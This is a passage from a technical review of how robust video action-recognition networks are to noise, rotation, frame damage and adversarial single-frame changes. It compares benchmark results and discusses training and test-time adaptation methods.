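| I3D | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.74 → 0.30 |
| SlowFast | 0.70 → 0.83 | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.76 → 0.10 |
| X3D | 0.71 → 0.87 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.39 |
| TimeSformer | 0.82 → 0.97 | 0.74 → 0.94 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| MViT | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.87 → 0.75 | – |

On Kinetics, all six models tolerate random rotation, where the angle changes between frames, better than constant rotation. Schiappa and colleagues suggest that random angles leave some frames close to upright, and that a model that recognises actions from appearance can use those frames. On SSv2, the three convolutional models do much worse under random rotation than under constant rotation. SlowFast's accuracy, inferred from its scores, is about 47% under constant rotation and about 6% under random rotation. TimeSformer performs almost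 equally well under both.

Constant and random rotation don't use matching angles. As severity increases, the constant angle θ grows, while random rotation draws from a wider range of angles. If that range runs from −θ to θ, the average tilt is only θ/2, so random rotation could distort individual frames less. This might explain all of random rotation's advantage on Kinetics.

The mismatch is a much weaker explanation for the collapse on SSv2. If both datasets used the same settings, the same random angles left SlowFast with 83% of its accuracy on Kinetics but only 10% on SSv2. Tilted objects alone are unlikely to cause this difference, since a constant tilt affects SlowFast about equally on both datasets. False motion is the more likely cause. The ten clips per Kinetics video may also contribute, because they give the model more chances to receive nearly upright frames.

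Models can evidently tolerate some false motion between frames, even on SSv2, depending on its kind and amount. Schiappa and colleagues also shook the picture by cropping a 224-pixel square from a different place in each 256-pixel frame, which can shift the picture by up to 32 pixels in each direction. All four models kept 92% or 93% of their SSv2 accuracy, with SlowFast at 93%.

The rotation results don't divide neatly between convolutional and attention models either. MViT is a transformer, but on HMDB51 it falls from 0.87 to 0.75 when the rotation becomes random. Without pretraining it falls from 0.80 to 0.42, while R3D, which uses 3D convolutions, rises from 0.71 to 0.87. Frame spacing fits the HMDB51 results better. SlowFast and MViT sample every second and every fourth frame, the closest spacing of the six models, and they are the two that do worse under random rotation. Frames that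 close together normally look almost the same, so a sudden turn between them is unlike anything the models saw in training. With only six models, though, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

Rotation tests can't replace noise tests when choosing a model. On SSv2, TimeSformer is far ahead of X3D under random rotation (0.73 against 0.39), but X3D is ahead under Gaussian noise (0.57 against 0.46). SlowFast does very badly in both tests.

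### Attention, pretraining and size

Schiappa and colleagues conclude that transformers are generally more robust than convolutional networks. Transformers often have more pretraining, which could explain their advantage, but the paper also compares MViT, a transformer, with SlowFast, a convolutional network, when neither is pretrained. On clean UCF101 videos, SlowFast reached about 72% accuracy and MViT about 69%. Gaussian noise lowered SlowFast to about 24% and MViT to about 47%. MViT's advantage under noise must therefore come from something other than pretraining, such as its attention layers, its frame sampling or how it was trained on UCF101. This comparison doesn't show whether temporal models are more robust than image models, because both networks combine frames.

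The effect of pretraining on noise robustness varies from model to model. The table shows relative robustness averaged over the four types of noise, first for models trained from scratch, then for those pretrained on Kinetics.

| Model | UCF101-P | HMDB51-P |
|---|---|---|
| R3D | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| I3D | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| SlowFast | 0.45 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.52 |
| X3D | 0.44 → 0.31 | 0.54 → 0.34 |
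| MViT | 0.78 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.89 |

The paper lists 0.56 for SlowFast trained from scratch on HMDB51, but the model's scores for the four noise types average 0.66, so the table uses 0.66.

Schiappa and colleagues also conclude that pretraining helps transformers more than convolutional networks. Under noise, this holds on HMDB51 but not on UCF101, where R3D gains 15 points and MViT gains 9. MViT's largest gains on UCF101 are under camera motion, where its relative robustness rises from 0.55 to 0.89, and under changes to the order or timing of frames, where it rises from 0.73 to 0.93. The comparison also includes only one transformer, because the paper has no version of TimeSformer trained from scratch.

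These effects complicate comparisons between off-the-shelf image and video models, because the two seldom have the same pretraining. In the table, pretraining shifts a model's relative robustness by up to 20 points in one direction and 15 in the other. A ten-point gap between two differently pretrained models could therefore be unrelated to how they combine frames.

Fine-tuning may also matter. In Alrasheed and colleagues' comparison on SSv2, the frozen V-JEPA 2 was more accurate than the fine-tuned VideoMAE and TimeSformer on both clean and corrupted video. When large parts of the video were hidden, the fine-tuned models' accuracy collapsed, even though they had been trained on SSv2. Alrasheed and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning improves clean accuracy but reduces tolerance to missing information. V-JEPA 2's different pretraining could also explain the result. All three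 networks are temporal, so robustness can differ greatly even among temporal models.

In one of the two benchmark papers, Yi and colleagues report that robustness increases with a model's capacity and with the computation it uses. In the other, Schiappa and colleagues cite that finding and reply that more parameters don't necessarily make a model more robust.

The clearest evidence that model size affects robustness comes from Yi and colleagues, who compared two depths of the same network. Over all corruptions, 3D ResNet-50 kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy than 3D ResNet-18, both on Mini Kinetics (81.1% against 80.5%) and on Mini SSV2 (81.2% against 80.3%). Under shot noise alone, the deeper network kept less of its accuracy on Mini Kinetics (68% against 72%) but more on Mini SSV2 (69% against 64%).

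Yi and colleagues also point to TimeSformer, which has 121.3 million parameters compared with 46.4 million for 3D ResNet-50. But it differs from the convolutional networks in much more than size. The evidence on computation is mixed. On Mini Kinetics, the share of accuracy kept over all corruptions rises with computation from X3D to SlowFast to 3D ResNet-50. On Mini SSV2, X3D keeps the largest share, 81.6%, despite using the least computation of the three.

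Schiappa and colleagues' counterexamples are X3D, which is comparatively robust despite its small size, and MViT, which matches TimeSformer with less than a third as many parameters. Under noise, MViT keeps a larger share of its accuracy than TimeSformer on all three datasets where the paper tested both. These comparisons show that a small network can be more robust than a large one, but they don't isolate the effect of size because the architectures also differ. Yi and colleagues' results support a slight average benefit from depth, which is compatible with the weaker claim that a larger network isn't necessarily more robust.

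### Whether temporal models use the order of frames

A network with temporal filters may still classify videos mostly by appearance. Hwang and colleagues tested this on Kinetics in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*. They took 1,900 videos that I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D had all labelled correctly and replaced all the frames in each clip with copies of a single frame. With no motion left, the four networks still labelled between 62.3% and 69.4% of the videos correctly. Shuffling all the frames of a clip reduced accuracy less than repeating one frame.

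The effect of shuffling depended on the video. A video of someone riding a horse at a stable was always labelled correctly after shuffling, because the horse and the background were enough to identify the action. A video of someone eating chips in front of a plain wooden wall had few such clues, and shuffling often changed its label.

Hwang and colleagues built a small artificial dataset in which a shape moves in one of eight directions and the direction is the only clue to the class. A 3D network still scored 28.7% on fully shuffled videos, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They attribute this to groups of neighbouring frames that stay in sequence by chance, which let the first temporal filters detect movement. Good accuracy on shuffled video therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores motion.

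SlowFast labelled 69.4% of the frozen clips correctly, which helps to interpret its losses under noise. If noise only made its motion features useless, SlowFast should keep a broadly similar share of its accuracy on noisy Kinetics videos. In Schiappa and colleagues' tests, it kept 72% of its accuracy under shot noise but only 36% under Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise must also have damaged the appearance features, or created false motion that pushed the network towards wrong labels. The comparison is rough, because the frozen clips came from videos that four networks all labelled correctly, and these are probably easier than average.

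Motion matters for some Kinetics classes, but averages over the whole dataset obscure this. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses a subset of Temporal-50, a set of 50 classes that other researchers chose by comparing how well people recognised normal and shuffled videos. Thirty-two of the 50 classes come from Kinetics-400. An evaluator could add noise to the Kinetics videos and compare the drop in accuracy on those 32 classes with the drop on the rest. This would use one trained model and one source of footage, which comparisons between Kinetics and SSv2 can't do.

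The models use frame order on SSv2. When Schiappa and colleagues played the videos backwards, I3D, SlowFast and X3D kept between 22% and 26% of their accuracy, and TimeSformer kept 46%. A model that ignored order would have kept all of it. Reversing a video often changes the correct answer, so TimeSformer's higher score suggests that it uses direction less than the others do. It also kept 98% of its accuracy when frames were shuffled within segments, compared with 56% for I3D and 58% for SlowFast. Its steadiness under random rotation may therefore come from relying less on motion rather than from detecting it more reliably. This explanation fits TimeSformer's lower clean accuracy on SSv2, which its robustness scores imply is about 55%, compared with just over 60% for the other three.

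Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, looked for features inside the networks that detect motion. A feature that seems to detect leftward movement may only detect the object's position in each frame. To tell the two apart, they made 3,000 videos of a white ball on a grey background, choosing the starting positions so that the ball's position had the same distribution at every moment. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position then has the same average activation at every moment, so that average can't rise and fall with the ball's speed, direction or acceleration. Any feature whose average activation does must depend on more than the current frame.

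The test flagged 55% of the final-layer dimensions in TimeSformer as carrying motion information, 29% in V-JEPA 2, 70% in VideoMAE and 92% in a version of VideoMAE fine-tuned on SSv2. It flagged none in DINOv2, an image encoder that processes each frame separately. The percentages don't measure how much each network depends on motion, because a dimension can carry both motion and appearance, and the test can miss motion features that behave differently from the quantities it checks.

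Li and colleagues then erased sets of features and measured accuracy on 1,740 SSv2 videos. They chose the sets using a second network that breaks the encoder's output into a larger set of more specific features.

| Model | Nothing erased | Motion features erased | Random features erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on SSv2 | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 56.2% |
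| TimeSformer | 49.5% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Erasing motion features did more harm than erasing random ones in VideoMAE and TimeSformer, but slightly less in V-JEPA 2. In TimeSformer, erasing features with little sign of motion did about as much harm as erasing the motion features. This may be because the final classification layers detect movement by comparing static features from different frames. DINOv2 with a trained classifier can do respectably on SSv2 this way. If V-JEPA 2 works similarly, noise could harm its motion features without reducing its accuracy much. Li and colleagues used clean videos, so their experiment can't show whether this happens.

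The vision encoders of many video-language models do little to compare frames. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) repeated each frame of a video four times and masked the copies in vertical strips, so that each showed a different quarter of the picture and the four together showed all of it. Accuracy on questions about the videos fell from 74% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 57% to 19% for GPT-5-nano, while people stayed above 92%. The models could decline to answer, so refusals may account for part of the loss. Both models date from 2025. A model could fail this test and still cope with noise, which leaves the whole picture faintly visible in every frame.

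Sethuraman and colleagues also examined the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, an open video-language model. Its first layer combines neighbouring frames in pairs, applying almost identical filters to the two frames (cosine similarity 0.996). The layer therefore averages each pair, which halves the variance of independent noise. The rest of the encoder processes each pair separately, and only the language model compares pairs. The encoder should thus respond to sensor noise much like an image model given slightly smoothed frames.

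## When only a few frames are damaged

A lost network packet, a flash of light or a hand over the lens may damage a few frames and leave the rest of the clip clean. Many video networks don't weight frames equally, and in some a single frame can determine the label. If a model gave 32 frames equal weight, one bad frame would contribute about 3% of the result and would rarely change the label.

### Why the other frames may not dilute the damage

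Suppose 31 clean frames each give "opening a door" a score of 2 and "cleaning a window" a score of 0, while one damaged frame gives them 0 and 10. Averaging over the frames gives 1.9 for the door and 0.3 for the window, so the model easily picks the right label. Taking each label's maximum instead gives 2 and 10, so the damaged frame makes the model pick the wrong one. Attention can produce either result. If the damaged frame's similarity score is 4 above that of every other frame, the usual exponential weighting gives it 64% of the weight, and the window scores 6.4 to the door's 0.7.

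Strides also give frames unequal weight. A temporal filter with a stride of 2 moves two frames at a time, which halves the number of time steps. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3D object detector with five such layers in a row, which shrink a clip of 8 to 32 frames to a single time step at the deepest level. The influence of each frame depends partly on where it falls relative to the filters' steps.

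Training can also make one frame matter most. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues compared this 3D detector with a 2D one that reads the frames as extra colour channels. The tasks were finding objects and actions in 12-frame clips of kidney transplants and locating the joints of cows in 20-frame clips. In both, the correct answers referred to the last frame. They hid frames by filling them with a plain average colour. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a detector finds the right things without false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

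| Frames hidden | Surgery, 2D | Surgery, 3D | Cows, 2D | Cows, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| Last frame | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.246 | 0.880 |
| All except the last | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.000 | 0.390 |

On surgical video, hiding one particular frame out of 12 lowered the 2D detector's score by 90%, while hiding the other 11 lowered it by 13%, so the unfamiliarity of blank frames can't by itself explain the larger drop. Hiding the last frame of the cow videos hurt the 3D detector far less than the 2D detector. But sharply lowering the resolution of the middle 60% of frames in those videos cut the 3D detector's score from 0.960 to 0.372, and the 2D detector's only from 0.953 to 0.943. A classifier that labels a whole clip is trained on labels that aren't tied to one frame, so it may rely less heavily on any one frame.

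### One altered frame

The clearest evidence on classifiers comes from Hwang, Kim and colleagues, in *Just One Moment* (2021). They altered a single frame in 32-frame clips from Kinetics-400, with changes computed to make each network misclassify the clip. The table shows how often the label became wrong when they altered the network's most vulnerable frame. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Model | Pixels change by at most 2 | Pixels change by at most 16 |
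|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 97% |

A person watching would be unlikely to notice the altered frame, which lasts about a thirtieth of a second. When 15 viewers compared the altered videos with the originals, they reported a difference no more often than when they compared two identical copies.

In I3D and SlowFast, every fourth frame was much more vulnerable than the rest. I3D's first layers use a five-frame filter that moves four frames at a time, so neighbouring filter positions share one frame. Hwang and colleagues measured the average size of the filter's weights as 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. The shared frame gets both the first and last weights, about 0.11 in total, which is about two-thirds of the weight in each group of four frames. In SlowFast, the slow pathway reads only every fourth frame, and the vulnerable frames are those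 that both pathways read.

The early layers of ir-CSN have no temporal stride, so it doesn't show the four-frame pattern, and its vulnerability is fairly even across the clip. Vulnerability is somewhat higher at the two ends, probably because the network pads the clip there with zeros. But damaging even the least vulnerable frame changed 75% of labels at the larger setting.

The pattern could also affect how consistent the predictions are over time. If a system moves its window forward one frame at a time, a single bad frame lands on a heavily weighted position in every fourth window. The label might then switch back and forth until the frame leaves the window, though Hwang and colleagues didn't test for this.

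Random noise did far less harm than the computed changes. When Hwang and colleagues added random values between −64 and 64 to one frame, the label changed in no more than about 12% of videos, whichever frame they chose. For I3D, a computed change of at most 2 altered the label in 83% of videos. Random noise still had more effect on some frames than on others, but a single grainy frame would usually not change the label.

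In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) used ordinary noise, blur and dead pixels, but trained a program by trial and error to choose where in the video to put them. They tested SlowFast, the older 3D network C3D, the frame-averaging TSN, and TSM, which passes some features between neighbouring frames. On HMDB51 and UCF101, Gaussian noise placed this way changed between 84% and 100% of the labels that had been correct. For TSN, it changed 94% on both datasets, so averaging scores over frames gave little protection.

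These rates measure how often a search that typically made several hundred attempts per video changed the label, not how often accidental damage would. If a randomly placed patch of noise changed the label only 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The sizes of the changes are also uncertain for one model, because the paper prints exactly the same three averages for C3D and TSM on HMDB51, which looks like a copying error.

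Neither study tested a transformer. The specific cause in I3D doesn't directly apply to V-JEPA 2, which groups frames into non-overlapping pairs, so each frame enters the network once. V-JEPA 2's attention could still concentrate on a few tokens, and only a test would show how much that matters.

### Lost data and frozen frames

Transmission faults are more common than attacks, and they often damage several frames in a row. In compressed video, an error can persist until the next complete frame arrives. The number of damaged frames that reach the model depends on how the video is sampled. If 30 consecutive frames of a 300-frame video are bad, a clip of 32 evenly spaced frames contains about three of them. A SlowFast clip that takes every second frame may contain as many as 15, or none.

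Yi and colleagues included two such faults in their benchmark: bit errors and packet loss, in which pieces of the data stream go missing. The table averages the losses of their eight models over five severities.

| Fault | Mini Kinetics-C | Mini SSV2-C |
|---|---|---|
| Bit errors | 10.9 points (16% of clean accuracy) | 13.4 points (24%) |
| Packet loss | 7.0 points (10%) | 7.1 points (13%) |

Bit errors and packet loss both reduced accuracy less than shot noise on every frame, which lowered it by about 20 points. Yi and colleagues remark that the Kinetics models performed fairly well even when people couldn't recognise some of the frames. That makes sense if one clean frame is often enough to identify the action. The Kinetics models' advantage over the SSv2 models is clear for bit errors but small for packet loss.

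The gap between the two datasets is much larger when frames are frozen. Schiappa and colleagues froze frames at random to imitate a video that stalls while loading. On Kinetics, all six models kept between 95% and 99% of their accuracy. On SSv2, I3D kept 43%, SlowFast 49%, X3D 65% and TimeSformer 76%. Freezing removes the motion between frames but leaves each frame looking normal, so a model that relies on appearance loses little accuracy.

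Black frames, like other blank or average-coloured frames, would take the input outside what the model saw in training. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), which explains a model's predictions by removing parts of its input, instead repeats a neighbouring frame to remove motion alone.

A frozen frame hides motion and then compresses it into one jump, while a black frame adds two large changes that never happened. Suppose a filter subtracts each frame from the next, and a pixel brightens by 6 per frame, from 100 to 106 to 112 and so on. If copies of the second frame replace the next five frames, the filter outputs five zeros and then a jump of 36. If the third frame is black instead, the filter outputs −106 and then +118, nearly 20 times the real change.

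Briefly repeated frames may do little harm. When Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues duplicated every third frame, neither detector's score fell by more than 0.03 on either task.

### Finding where an action starts and ends

Temporal action detection is harder than labelling a clip, because the model has to find each action in a long video and mark its start and end. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Temporal Action Detection Models Against Temporal Corruptions*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) damaged only the central 1%, 5% or 10% of each action's frames. They used black frames, motion blur, overexposure, occlusion and packet loss.

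The table gives mAP in per cent on THUMOS14-C, their set of sports videos. A detection counts as correct only if its label is right and it overlaps the true interval for more than half of the total time the two cover. The names in brackets are the networks that supply the features. The last column shows the effect of a training method that Zeng and colleagues propose.

| Detector | Clean | Damaged | Share kept | Damaged, with new training |
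|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E-TAD (SlowFast) | 56.4 | 30.6 | 54% | – |
| BasicTAD (SlowOnly) | 59.2 | 37.7 | 64% | – |
| AFSD (I3D) | 46.1 | 34.5 | 75% | – |
| TemporalMaxer (I3D) | 60.7 | 47.8 | 79% | 52.0 |
| ActionFormer (I3D) | 61.5 | 50.6 | 82% | 54.0 |
| TriDet (I3D) | 61.3 | 51.7 | 84% | 54.1 |
| ActionFormer (VideoMAEv2) | 73.8 | 58.3 | 79% | 68.3 |
| TriDet (VideoMAEv2) | 75.2 | 61.1 | 81% | 68.3 |

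Black frames did the most damage. With VideoMAEv2 features, TriDet scored 75.2 on clean video, but 64.4, 42.4 and 23.6 when a black stretch covered 1%, 5% and 10% of the action. Motion blur over the same 10% only lowered the score to 67.8. With features from the older I3D, TriDet scored 33.1 when 10% of the action was black, which is higher than with VideoMAEv2, a transformer that is the stronger encoder on clean video.

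Damaging a few frames mostly left the predicted action labels intact. Zeng and colleagues estimated how much TriDet's score would rise if they removed each kind of error. Removing badly placed boundaries would add 5.5 points on clean video and 8.1 on damaged video, while removing wrong labels would add about half a point on either. The labels held up partly because the test was designed to leave at least 90% of each action clean.

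The position of the damaged frames also mattered. Five black frames lowered the scores of ActionFormer and TemporalMaxer most when the frames were at the centre of an action. Scores rose slightly above those for clean video when the frames were near its start or end. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models mistake the black frames for the action's boundary.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the effect of a blackout at the centre of an action. If the blackout splits the action into two detections of equal length, each covers slightly less than half of the true interval, so both count as wrong even with the right label. A split nearer one end leaves a longer detection that still counts as correct. Splits might not matter for a system that needs only the label, but they would matter for one that counts or times actions.

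On ActivityNet-v1.3-C, a larger and more varied set, the losses ranged from 1.8 to 21.5 points, but the largest figure may overstate the effect of the damage. TriDet, using features from a network called TSP, fell from 36.7 to between 20.6 and 20.7 when 1% of an action's frames had packet loss, overexposure, blur or occlusion. Four such different faults are unlikely to do almost exactly the same harm, so a mismatch in how the researchers computed the clean and damaged features could explain much of the drop. With the same features, ActionFormer similarly lost six or seven points at the mildest level of these faults and at most about one more at the harshest.

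The proposed training has two parts. FrameDrop pairs each action with a neighbouring stretch of background and blacks out one random frame in each pair. Including the background matters because models trained with black frames only inside actions did worse on clean video. The Temporal-Robust Consistency loss encourages the model to locate actions equally well with and without the black frames.

For each true action, the method selects the K detections whose centres are closest to the action's centre, once from the clean video and once from the damaged one. It measures how well each detection overlaps the true interval and treats the two lists of overlaps as distributions, p_clean and p_damaged. With p_t as their average, the loss is

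L = ½ × [KL(p_t ‖ p_clean) + KL(p_t ‖ p_damaged)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The loss is also zero when the model makes the same poor detections on both videos, so the model still needs the ordinary detection loss to learn where actions begin and end.

For TriDet with VideoMAEv2 features, FrameDrop alone raised the score on damaged video from 61.1 to 65.5, and adding the consistency loss raised it to 68.3. The score on clean video went from 75.2 to 74.8 with FrameDrop alone and to 75.6 with both. The model also improved on faults absent from its training, from 63.5 to 70.4 under packet loss and from 63.4 to 69.8 under occlusion. On ActivityNet, the method added only 0.2 to 2.1 points on damaged video, and three of the four detectors became slightly worse on clean video.

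## Training on noise, adapting at test time and smoothing the output

Training a network on noisy video makes it more accurate on noisy video, but usually less accurate on clean video and video with other kinds of corruption. Engineers can also adapt a trained network to the video it processes in use, or smooth its output over time. Adaptation requires test video, and smoothing delays the network's response when the action changes.

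### Adding noise to the training videos

Yi and colleagues retrained their 3D ResNet-18 on videos with added Gaussian noise, at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test videos | Mini Kinetics: trained clean | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Mini SSV2: trained clean | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
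|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.2 | 63.6 | 57.8 | 53.0 | 47.5 | 45.7 |
| Shot noise | 47.7 | 61.9 | 60.7 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 46.4 |
| Rain | 45.8 | 50.6 | 46.6 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 36.5 |
| Fog | 40.5 | 28.7 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| Contrast | 43.0 | 28.2 | 16.9 | 42.9 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| Motion blur | 53.4 | 45.4 | 37.2 | 34.9 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Bit errors | 55.8 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 40.3 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
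| Average of all 12 corruptions | 53.3 | 50.1 | 43.8 | 42.6 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

Training with the weaker noise raised accuracy under shot noise by 14.2 points on Mini Kinetics and 9.8 on Mini SSV2. Accuracy also rose under rain but fell under the other ten corruptions.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much of the footage is noisy. Suppose a camera produces only clean video and video with shot noise like the benchmark's. On Mini Kinetics, training with the weaker noise is better overall once more than about 15% of the footage is noisy, because it gains 14.2 points on noisy video and loses 2.6 on clean video. On Mini SSV2, where the loss on clean video is larger, the threshold is about 36%. Any fog in the footage would raise both thresholds.

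After training with the stronger noise, the network was more accurate on Mini Kinetics under shot noise (60.7%) than on clean video (57.8%). Batch normalisation could explain part of this. If most training clips are noisy, the layers store the feature means of noisy video, and the features of clean video are shifted from those means. Mixing clean clips into training should reduce the problem, but Yi and colleagues don't report doing this.

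They also trained the network on one benchmark corruption at a time, at severity 3, using 40 Kinetics classes. Training on shot noise raised accuracy under shot noise from 57.4% to 73.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.9% to 71.5%. This time it didn't help with rain, where accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.2%. Training on rain left accuracy under shot noise almost unchanged, at 57.6%. These results make Yi and colleagues' explanation for the earlier gain in rain, that the two corruptions are similar, look weaker.

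Training on fog raised accuracy in fog from 39.0% to 55.7%, but accuracy on clean video fell sharply, to 41.6%. The network's average accuracy over all corruptions, 41.8%, was the lowest in the experiment, yet its relative robustness was the highest, at 100.5%, because it was no more accurate on clean video.

Training on damaged video can improve accuracy on damaged video with little loss on clean video. Training on videos with bit errors raised accuracy under bit errors from 67.3% to 73.4% and under packet loss from 72.0% to 75.1%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Zeng and colleagues trained with black frames, which also improved action detection on damaged video, with little or no loss in performance on clean sports video.

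### The conjecture about false temporal information

Yi and colleagues conjecture that random noise in each frame adds temporal information to a video and corrupts the real temporal information, in addition to the spatial damage. If so, a network trained on such noise learns from flicker as well as movement. They didn't test this, and their results only partly support it.

Training with the weaker noise lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points on Mini SSV2 and 2.6 on Mini Kinetics. A larger drop on Mini SSV2 would be expected if the training mainly impairs the recognition of motion. But with the stronger noise, the drop was larger on Mini Kinetics, at 8.4 points compared with 7.3 on Mini SSV2.

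Fog and low contrast do not change how things move, so the heavy losses under them suggest another cause. Noise hides faint edges and textures, so a network trained on noisy video may learn to disregard faint signals, and fog and low contrast make most of the picture faint. This explanation would apply equally to a network trained on still images.

Training the same network twice could separate the two explanations, once with one noise pattern shared by all the frames of a clip and once with a fresh pattern of equal strength in each frame. Both versions damage single frames equally, but only the fresh patterns add flicker. If false temporal information causes the harm, the network trained on shared noise should keep more of its clean accuracy, especially on Mini SSV2. If both networks lose equal accuracy in fog and low contrast, the faint signal is the more likely cause there.

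The experiment would also need an image model that averages its scores over frames. Such a model can't detect flicker, so its results should depend much less on whether the training noise is shared across frames or independent in each one. The test videos should include both kinds of noise. Subtracting frames removes shared noise, so a network trained on shared noise may learn to rely on frame differences and then fail on independent noise.

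### Perturbed training in convolutional networks and transformers

Schiappa and colleagues got more favourable results for some convolutional networks. They trained on UCF101 videos with random perturbations at severities 1 to 3. One training set used speckle noise, Gaussian noise and rotation, another changed the order or timing of frames, and a third mixed the two. A fourth used PixMix, which blends pictures with fractal patterns. Each frame was blended with a different fractal.

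They then tested the networks on the YouTube clips of UCF101-DS. The table compares each network with a version trained on clean UCF101. A score above 1 means training with perturbations helped.

| Network | Noise and rotation | Frame order and timing | Mixed | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| X3D | 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| R2D1 (a convolutional network) | 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
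| MViT (a transformer) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The paper defines the score as 2 minus the clean-trained version's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the version trained on perturbed video. X3D's score of 1.25 means its clean-trained version was on average 0.75 times as accurate as the other. MViT's score of 0.08 means its clean-trained version was 1.92 times as accurate, so training on noise and rotation roughly halved MViT's accuracy.

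Schiappa and colleagues conclude that perturbed training benefits convolutional networks more than transformers. Their evidence on transformers comes only from MViT, whose scores also fell sharply when the training changed the order or timing of frames but left each image intact. A training recipe that suits convolutional networks but not MViT could produce the same scores. Results also varied among the convolutional networks, and R2D1 became worse after training on noise and rotation.

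PixMix is relevant to the conjecture about false temporal information because changing the fractal in every frame creates a lot of flicker. ResNet50 still improved, so flicker in training evidently doesn't harm every network, but R2D1 became much worse.

Schiappa and colleagues' experiments differ from Yi and colleagues' in several ways that could affect the results. They trained with several perturbations at three strengths, which probably makes a network less specialised in one kind of noise. At least ResNet50 and MViT also started from weights pretrained on Kinetics. Apart from its low-light clips, UCF101-DS contains little that resembles sensor noise, so better scores there don't show that a network is more accurate on grainy video.

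### Filtering noise inside a transformer

A network can also be designed to filter out noise without being trained on it. *RobustFormer* (Bastola, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) builds wavelet transforms into the transformer VideoMAE. These split a signal into averages and differences of neighbouring values. In the simplest version, ignoring a scale factor, the pixel values 100 and 106 become an average of 103 and a half-difference of 3.

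The transform works across time, height and width, turning each block of 2 × 2 × 2 pixels into one average and seven differences. Some versions of RobustFormer discard the differences. If the noise is independent across pixels, averaging eight pixels cuts the noise variance to an eighth. The differences include the change between the two frames of each pair, so discarding them also removes the fastest motion. Slower motion is still visible from one pair to the next.

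Some versions also change the attention layers to compare tokens using only the averaged part of each token's representation, which is meant to stop noise from distorting the attention weights. The layers still combine unfiltered values so that the output keeps its detail.

Bastola and colleagues trained all the versions on clean video only. On Kinetics-400P, RobustFormer kept 90% or 91% of its clean accuracy under noise, while the ordinary VideoMAE kept 92%. VideoMAE kept more than RobustFormer under Gaussian noise (88% against 85% to 87%) and impulse noise (87% against 83% to 86%). Averaging does not remove impulse noise well, since one pixel jumping from 100 to 255 raises the average of its block by 19. RobustFormer kept more under motion blur (88% or 89% against 85%).

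The gains on still images were clearer. On images with Gaussian noise, the error of a version that discards the differences was 51.9% of AlexNet's, compared with 56.7% for the same transformer without wavelets. On ImageNet-P, it changed its label on 12.2% of frames instead of 13.4%. The benefit may not carry over to video because VideoMAE's first layer already combines blocks of pixels from neighbouring frames with learned weights, so it could learn to average them without a wavelet transform.

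For anyone choosing a model, the VideoMAE result may be more useful than the wavelets. The ordinary VideoMAE transformer, trained without noise, kept 88% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise, while the 3D convolutional networks kept less than half of theirs in the same kind of test.

### Adapting to unlabelled test video

Training on noise requires guessing which corruption the videos will have. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a trained network using the unlabeled test footage. *Temporal Coherent Test-Time Optimization for Robust Video Classification* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, TeCo.

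The first change is to the normalisation layers. TeCo replaces μ_s, the mean that batch normalisation stored in training, with

μ = α·μ_s + (1 − α)·μ_t,

where μ_t is the mean on the test videos, and treats the variance in the same way. The default α is 0.4. If noise raises a feature's mean by 0.40, as in the earlier ReLU example, the blended mean rises by 0.24 and leaves a shift of 0.16. Setting α to 0 would remove the whole average shift, but the mean of a small batch of clips is only a rough estimate. No value of α can remove the part of the shift that varies with a unit's clean input.

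TeCo then trains the network to give more decisive answers. It takes a clip with frames spread across the whole video and reduces the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

H = −[p_1·log p_1 + … + p_K·log p_K],

where K is the number of labels. If "opening a door" has a probability of 0.6 and "cleaning a window" 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33.

Reducing entropy helps if the leading label is usually right, but it also reinforces confident mistakes. Entropy is at its minimum even when the network gives every video the same label with full confidence, and heavy noise already pushes networks towards doing this. TeCo limits the risk by updating all the weights in the early layers but only the normalisation parameters in the deeper ones. Updating every weight in the network instead lowered average accuracy on corrupted Mini Kinetics from 56.9% to 56.2%.

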